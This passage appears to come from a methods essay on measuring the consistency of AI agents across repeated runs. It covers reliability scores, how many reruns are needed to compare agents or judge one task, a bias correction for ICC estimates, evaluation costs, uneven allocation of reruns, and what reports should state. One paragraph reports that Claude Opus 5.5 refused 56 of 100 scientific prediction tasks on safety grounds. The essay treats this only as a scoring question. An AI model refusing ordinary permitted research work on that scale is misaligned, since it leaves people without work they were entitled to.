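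"Reliability" here covers much more than agreement between runs. The overall score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness, and predictability (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results). Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total. Robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so it has little room to rise. Slow growth in the overall score is therefore weak evidence about whether agents now pass the same tasks more consistently across runs.

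The tracker's outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The table shows eight of the 15 agents and includes the lowest score possible at each agent's accuracy. The last column adjusts for that minimum in the same way as the intraclass correlation.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible | Adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
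| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of all 15, mainly because it fails so often. After an adjustment for accuracy, the four most accurate agents score from 0.71 to 0.80, and the other eleven from 0.55 to 0.73. These four seem somewhat more consistent than their accuracy alone would explain.

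This calculation is rough because the tracker combines two benchmarks into one accuracy figure. The adjusted scores are all slightly too high because each task was run only five times, but correcting them wouldn't change their order. Accuracy is also an imperfect stand-in for age, since a small new model can be less accurate than a large old one. The Princeton team found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more.

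Across repeated runs, all 15 agents were more consistent in the mix of actions they used than in the order they took them. Consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order.

The team also repaired its GAIA setup for the latest version. Before the repair, agents could find some answers in a file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They also failed every task that involved a common type of spreadsheet because the setup lacked the necessary software. Those failures look perfectly consistent, so scores from before and after the repair may differ even if the agent hasn't changed.

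The table shows two pairs of models on Terminal-Bench. Each pair comes from the same family, which makes the comparison more direct. The last column gives the estimated number of tasks that would have mixed results over five runs if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

| Model | Passed on the first run | Mixed results | Mixed if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 42% | 81% |
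| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56% | 30% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 36% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 27% | 81% |

Accuracy can't explain why GPT-6.1 Sol had fewer mixed results than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the newer model's pass rate is closer to 50%, which should have produced more of them. For the Opus models, higher accuracy would account for about half of the drop. The 95% intervals overlap in both pairs of models, so either improvement could be due to chance, and the leaderboard entries may also have used different scaffolds.

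On Agents' Last Exam, where the scaffold was the same, the share of tasks with varied results instead rose from 22% for Opus 5 to 38% for Opus 5.5, although each model passed 20 of the 50 tasks in its original runs. Sonnet 5.5's share was 28%, while Sonnet 4.6's was 46% in one round of testing and 25% in the other, so whether the share rose or fell between the Sonnet models depends on which round is used.

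These results don't establish that newer models vary less after accounting for accuracy. Sediqin's team compares models using a separate interval for each, which ignores that the models attempted the same tasks. A paired test could detect a smaller change from the same runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses two such tests. McNemar's test counts the tasks that the agent starts solving on every run and those it no longer solves on every run. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect an improvement from two successes in five runs to four.

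### Longer tasks

The most consistent result comes from short tasks. GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per OSWorld task on average, while the tasks in Agents' Last Exam are much longer and gave more mixed results. But the models, scoring and difficulty also differ between those tests, so length may not be the reason. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran Astra at the same setting on OSWorld 2.0, where it took about 15 minutes per task and scored 68%, but they compared five runs only on OSWorld, where the tasks are shorter.

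In the scientific tasks, consistency didn't always fall as run time increased. Promoter prediction took longer than the astronomy questions but was more consistent. RNA folding took the longest but was more consistent than the redshift task. Four tasks are too few to show a trend in either direction.

Longer tasks can also make an agent look more consistent than it is, if the evaluator leaves out runs that don't finish. Only 62% of the RNA folding runs ended before the time limit, and 72% of the configurations finished on some of their five runs but not on others. The consistency score of 0.83 covers only the completed runs. Someone who needs the result within 20 minutes would count the unfinished runs as failures.

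Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) propose a framework for measuring reliability on long tasks in *Beyond pass@1*. Like Rabanser and colleagues, they measure whether a run succeeds separately from how well it scores when it does, and Wiedmann's team follows them. The separation is useful on long tasks because an agent may finish only some of its runs but do equally good work in each one it finishes. A single average would hide this, and such an agent might benefit more from extra time than from a better method.

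## Are three to five runs enough?

Whether three to five runs per task are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, they can reveal a gap of two to three points between two agents. They are also enough to estimate an agent's consistency over a whole benchmark, if the benchmark has many tasks. They are far too few to establish that an agent will reliably pass one particular task.

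### Comparing two agents on 500 tasks

Suppose two agents attempt the same 500 tasks, and the evaluator cares only about those tasks. Both agents follow the GPT-5 pattern, in which a third of the tasks have a success probability of 0.5 and the agent always or never solves the rest. The within-task variance W is then 1/12. With R runs per task for each agent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

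√(2W / (500 × R)) = 1.83 points / √R

A true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The second column of the table gives this smallest detectable gap. The third treats the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger pool and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the agents' success probabilities. The last two columns assume that one agent is truly two points better on these 500 tasks.

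| Runs per task | Detectable gap, these tasks | Detectable gap, tasks of this kind | Chance of detecting a 2-point gap | Chance that the weaker agent scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 points | 6.0 points | 19% | 14% |
| 3 | 3.0 points | 4.4 points | 48% | 3% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 4.0 points | 69% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 3.6 points | 93% | under 0.1% |

Three runs per task are usually enough to rank the better agent first, but they detect a two-point gap only about half the time. Detecting a one-point gap would take 27 runs per task.

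Real agents can vary more than the example, which used a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The median on SWE-bench Verified was 1.5, which raises the detectable gap to 3.4 points with three runs and 2.7 with five. At 0.7 points, the lowest standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a one-point gap takes 8 runs instead of 36.

The number of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. With five runs per task on 100 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is 5.1 points, the same as with one run per task on 500 tasks. With five runs per task on 50 tasks, it is 7.2 points.

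Even on a tiny benchmark, a few repeats can show that an apparent lead is false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes two configurations that each attempted five tasks once, with each task scored on a scale from 0 to 1. One configuration led by 0.054, mostly because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. After three runs per configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from -0.0005 to 0.0074. Both configurations scored 0.800 every time on the task that had produced the original lead.

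Three runs are too few to rank agents whose true performance is close. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents by the AUC they achieve on held-out data. If two scaffolds use the same model and each gets three runs, the weaker one scores higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws. The widest gap between two scaffolds on one model was 0.0053, and detecting it would take about 66 runs of each. That run count is probably too low, because picking the widest gap after seeing the results tends to exaggerate it.

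### Judging one task

An agent that passes every run of a task may still fail it often. After n passes in n runs, the lower limit of the exact 95% interval is the success probability at which such a streak would occur 2.5% of the time:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs, all passed | Lower limit for p | Chance that a task with p = 0.8 looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 33% |
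| 8 | 0.63 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.79 | 3% |
| 36 | 0.90 | under 0.1% |

Five passes out of five are thus compatible with an agent that fails half the time. With METR's six runs per task, a perfect record would raise the lower limit on the success rate only to 0.54. Mixed results are hardly more informative, since three passes in five give an interval from 0.15 to 0.95.

The limits also depend on the method used to calculate them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation kit for small coding agents, uses Wilson intervals, a common approximation. When every run succeeds, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is 0.44 with three runs and 0.57 with five. Evaluators who publish such intervals should name the method.

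Companies often want to know whether an update has broken a task that used to work. Three runs before the update and three after are too few to show this at the 5% level, even if the agent goes from three passes to none. Fisher's exact test gives a 10% probability that chance alone would divide the passes so unevenly. With five runs before and five after, a fall from five passes to one is just significant, at 4.8%, but a fall from five to two is not.

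These calculations ignore the agent's results on other tasks, which can make a perfect record more convincing. In the GPT-5 pattern, the agent always passes about 167 of the 500 tasks and has an even chance of passing another 167. After three runs, about 21 of the even-chance tasks would have perfect records by luck, making up 11% of all perfect records. After five runs, only about five would, or 3%. If the success probabilities of the mixed tasks were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks the agent sometimes fails would make up 20% of perfect records after three runs and 14% after five, though the agent would fail many of those tasks only rarely.

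A short list of tasks with perfect records is therefore useful for choosing what to test further. Checking that an agent passes a particular task at least 90% of the time takes dozens of runs of that task.

### Measuring consistency across a benchmark

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a December 2025 paper by Zairah Mustahsan and colleagues, recommends far more than five runs. They measured the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that lies between tasks, on GAIA and FRAMES. They used all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which has three levels of difficulty, and 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. All models answered each question 64 times except o4-mini deep research, which answered each one eight times because of its cost. Another model graded the answers, and runs longer than two minutes counted as wrong.

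On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 with web search to 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search. The abstract gives the maximum as 0.71, but the results table lists 0.74. On the full GAIA set, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The last column below is calculated from the published variances.

| GAIA level | Model with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
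| 1 | GPT-4o | 23% | 0.56 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23% | 0.66 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 7% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44% | 0.63 | 19% |

Mustahsan and colleagues take GPT-5's higher ICC at Level 3 as evidence that it is more consistent there as well as more accurate. Its passes were more concentrated on particular questions. But if a user asked the same Level 3 question twice, GPT-5's two results would conflict about twice as often as GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o almost always failed.

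The team based its recommended number of runs on how the ICC estimate fell as runs were added. For GPT-4o at Level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. They concluded that estimates settle after 8 to 16 runs at Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 at Level 3.

Most of this fall comes from the formula. The team estimated the between-task variance as the variance of the task averages, without subtracting W/R, the part due to luck. With R runs, this raises the expected value of ICC/(1 - ICC) by about 1/R, which is large for two runs and negligible for 64. Subtracting 1/R from that ratio and converting back to ICC gives these corrected values.

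| Model and level | Published, 2 runs | Published, 64 runs | Corrected, 2 runs | Corrected, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, Level 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, Level 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

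In five of the six rows, the corrected value from two runs is within 0.02 of the value from 64 runs. The exception is GPT-4o at Level 3, which had only 26 questions and very few passes. The correction removes the bias but not the random error, so a single pair of runs could still give a poor estimate on a small set of questions.

The recommendation also concerns one number for the whole set of questions, not the agent's consistency on any single question. If an agent passes a question in all sixteen runs, the lower limit on its pass rate for that question is still only 0.79. To estimate a number for the whole set, adding questions helps more than adding runs per question. The FRAMES evaluation used 3,200 runs per model. The table shows the approximate standard error of the ICC for other ways of dividing that total between questions and runs per question, assuming the agent followed the GPT-5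 pattern.

| Questions | Runs per question | Standard error of the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.034 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.024 |
| 640 | 5 | 0.020 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.019 |

Mustahsan's team suggests aiming for a standard error of 0.03 or less. Under the same pattern, that takes about 370 questions with three runs each or 284 with five. Even with unlimited runs, it would take 247 questions, more than the 165 in GAIA's validation set.

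The same rule applies to accuracy. Even with 3,200 runs, GPT-5's 95% interval on FRAMES is 69% to 86%, because the runs covered only 50 questions.

### What the runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. According to Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, this paid for only one run per task for each combination of model and scaffold. Five runs per task would have cost about $200,000 at the same prices. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because running each task once would have cost an estimated $20,000.

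On the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Ndzomga found that agents cost from $0.08 to $32 per task, with a median of $3.26. Running all 50 tasks five times would cost $20 for the cheapest agent and $8,000 for the most expensive.

Longer tasks cost even more. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight hours to predict how the results of laboratory experiments would rank. The average cost of a scored run ranged from $0.22 for a DeepSeek model to $65.91 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort. Running thirteen configurations once on each of 100 public tasks cost about $17,100, so five runs per task would have cost about $85,000.

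Instead of repeating the whole test, the team ran Astra at the highest effort five more times on 29 tasks, one from each subfield. At the average price per run, those 145 runs cost roughly $9,600, compared with $33,000 for five repeats of all 100 tasks. On a scale from -1 to 1, scores on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. From this, the team estimated that run-to-run luck explained 20% of the variance in single-run scores, while the strengths and weaknesses of configurations on particular tasks explained 49%. The team could separate a leading group of agents from a trailing one, but could not rank the agents within either group.

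Running an agent at lower reasoning effort may save enough money for repeated runs. Astra scored no worse at medium effort than at the highest effort, and a medium-effort run cost $9.59, while a run at the highest effort cost almost seven times as much. But repeats at medium effort don't measure how consistent Astra is at the highest effort, because the two settings make different agents.

Evaluators can also save money by running fewer tasks. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, predict an agent's benchmark score by comparing its records with those of agents tested earlier. With 20 random SWE-bench Verified tasks, their predictions were off by 4.3 points on average, while the plain average of the 20 results was off by 8.2. The predictions are accurate enough for a first look at a new agent, but not for a comparison that depends on two or three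 points.

Ndzomga suggests keeping only the tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. This would free money for repeats. However, an agent's results on these tasks won't necessarily vary between runs, because a task can also fall in that range when half of the agents always pass it and the other half never do.

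### Spending reruns unevenly

Repeating a task that always ends the same way adds nothing to a score's precision. If the evaluator knew each task's success probability p, the best plan would be to allot runs in proportion to √(p(1 - p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. In the 500-task example, with an average of five runs per task, the 333 steady tasks would get one run each and the 167 mixed tasks 13 each. The smallest detectable gap would fall from 2.3 points to 1.4.

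In practice, the evaluator has to run the tasks to find the mixed ones. In Tu and colleagues' repeated runs, four of the 29 tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs, which makes it tempting to give such tasks more runs. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) confirms that allocating runs unevenly has little advantage unless variances differ substantially, as they did in these runs.

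But choosing which tasks get more runs based on their earlier results can bias the score. Suppose an evaluator runs every task three times, adds two runs wherever the results are mixed, and averages all the runs of each task. A task with a success probability of 0.8 will pass all three runs 51% of the time and score 100%. When it fails once or twice, the extra runs usually pull its score back toward 80%. Perfect scores get no such correction, so the task scores 84% on average. Similarly, a task with a success probability of 0.2 scores 16% on average. These errors cancel only if the benchmark has equal numbers of both kinds of task.

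Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoid this bias with a two-stage design:

1. Run every task the same number of times, as a pilot.
2. Use the pilot to divide the remaining runs, giving every task at least one new run.
3. Average the new runs of each task, then average over tasks.
4. Combine this score with the pilot score, using weights chosen before the evaluation began.

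The pilot can influence how many new runs a task gets, but not whether they pass, so both scores are right on average.

The benefit is small when runs are few. In the 500-task example, suppose each task gets three pilot runs and then an average of two new ones. About 125 tasks will have mixed pilot results and can get five new runs each, while the other 375 get one. Even with the best weights, the detectable gap falls only from 2.3 points to 2.2. With two pilot runs, the gap rises to 2.6 points, because half of the mixed tasks look steady and then get only one new run. *TS-Neyman* (2026) also warns that simple two-stage rules can perform more than ten times worse when the pilot is sparse.

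Shen and colleagues reduce this risk with a statistical model that doesn't assume a task is perfectly steady just because all its pilot runs agreed. They tested it on 107 pairings of an AI model with a set of questions. Compared with giving every task the same number of runs, it lowered the variance by an average of 12.8% at eight runs per task and 33.6% at 64. At eight runs, waiting for the pilot to finish cancelled the gain, and the benefit was clear only at 16 or more. They didn't test fewer than eight runs per task, and the AI models answered questions without acting as agents. Waiting for the pilot could matter more or less for agents, whose runs take longer.

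With three to five runs per task, running every task the same number of times is therefore a sensible default. An evaluator who wants to run some tasks more than others can choose them using results from an earlier version of the agent or from other agents. That can't introduce this bias, because the evaluator chooses the tasks before seeing any of the new agent's results.

### What a report should state

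A report should state the number of runs per task and whether the evaluator fixed it in advance. If some tasks have extra runs, it should also give the rule for adding them and confirm that each task still has equal weight in the score.

A report should also give the number of runs it leaves out and the reason. In Tu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks on safety grounds. It comes second to last, with an average of -0.329, if each missing answer gets the lowest possible score, but first if the average covers only the 44 tasks it completed. Tu and colleagues publish the results under both rules, along with the number of tasks behind each average.

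Reruns of interrupted attempts need the same care. The team reran an attempt once if a provider error, a cut-off session or the memory limit had stopped it. A provider error has little to do with the agent, but an agent can run out of memory because of the method it chose, and a rerun then gives it a second chance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* instead counts every run that hits a limit as unsolved. Either rule can be reasonable if the report states it and gives the number of runs affected.

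The report should state what stayed fixed: the exact versions of the model, scaffold and benchmark, the temperature or reasoning effort, the time and memory limits, and any model that simulated the user or graded the answers. It should also give the dates of the runs, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name. When comparing agents, the evaluation kit mixes their runs in one queue so that they share the same server load and time of day.

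If a test finds no significant gap, the kit uses the wording "no difference was detected" because its experiments were too small to show that two agents are equal. Adding the smallest detectable gap would show readers how large a difference the test could have missed.

Finally, the report should publish the number of passes on each task. A short summary already contains a lot of information. For 500 tasks that follow the GPT-5 pattern, with five runs each, it would look roughly like this:

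| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 172 | 26 | 52 | 52 | 26 | 172 |

These six numbers are enough to calculate the average score, the share of unanimous tasks, pass^k for up to five runs, the within-task variance and the ICC. They don't show which tasks gave mixed results, so comparing two agents task by task requires the full list, with one row per task.
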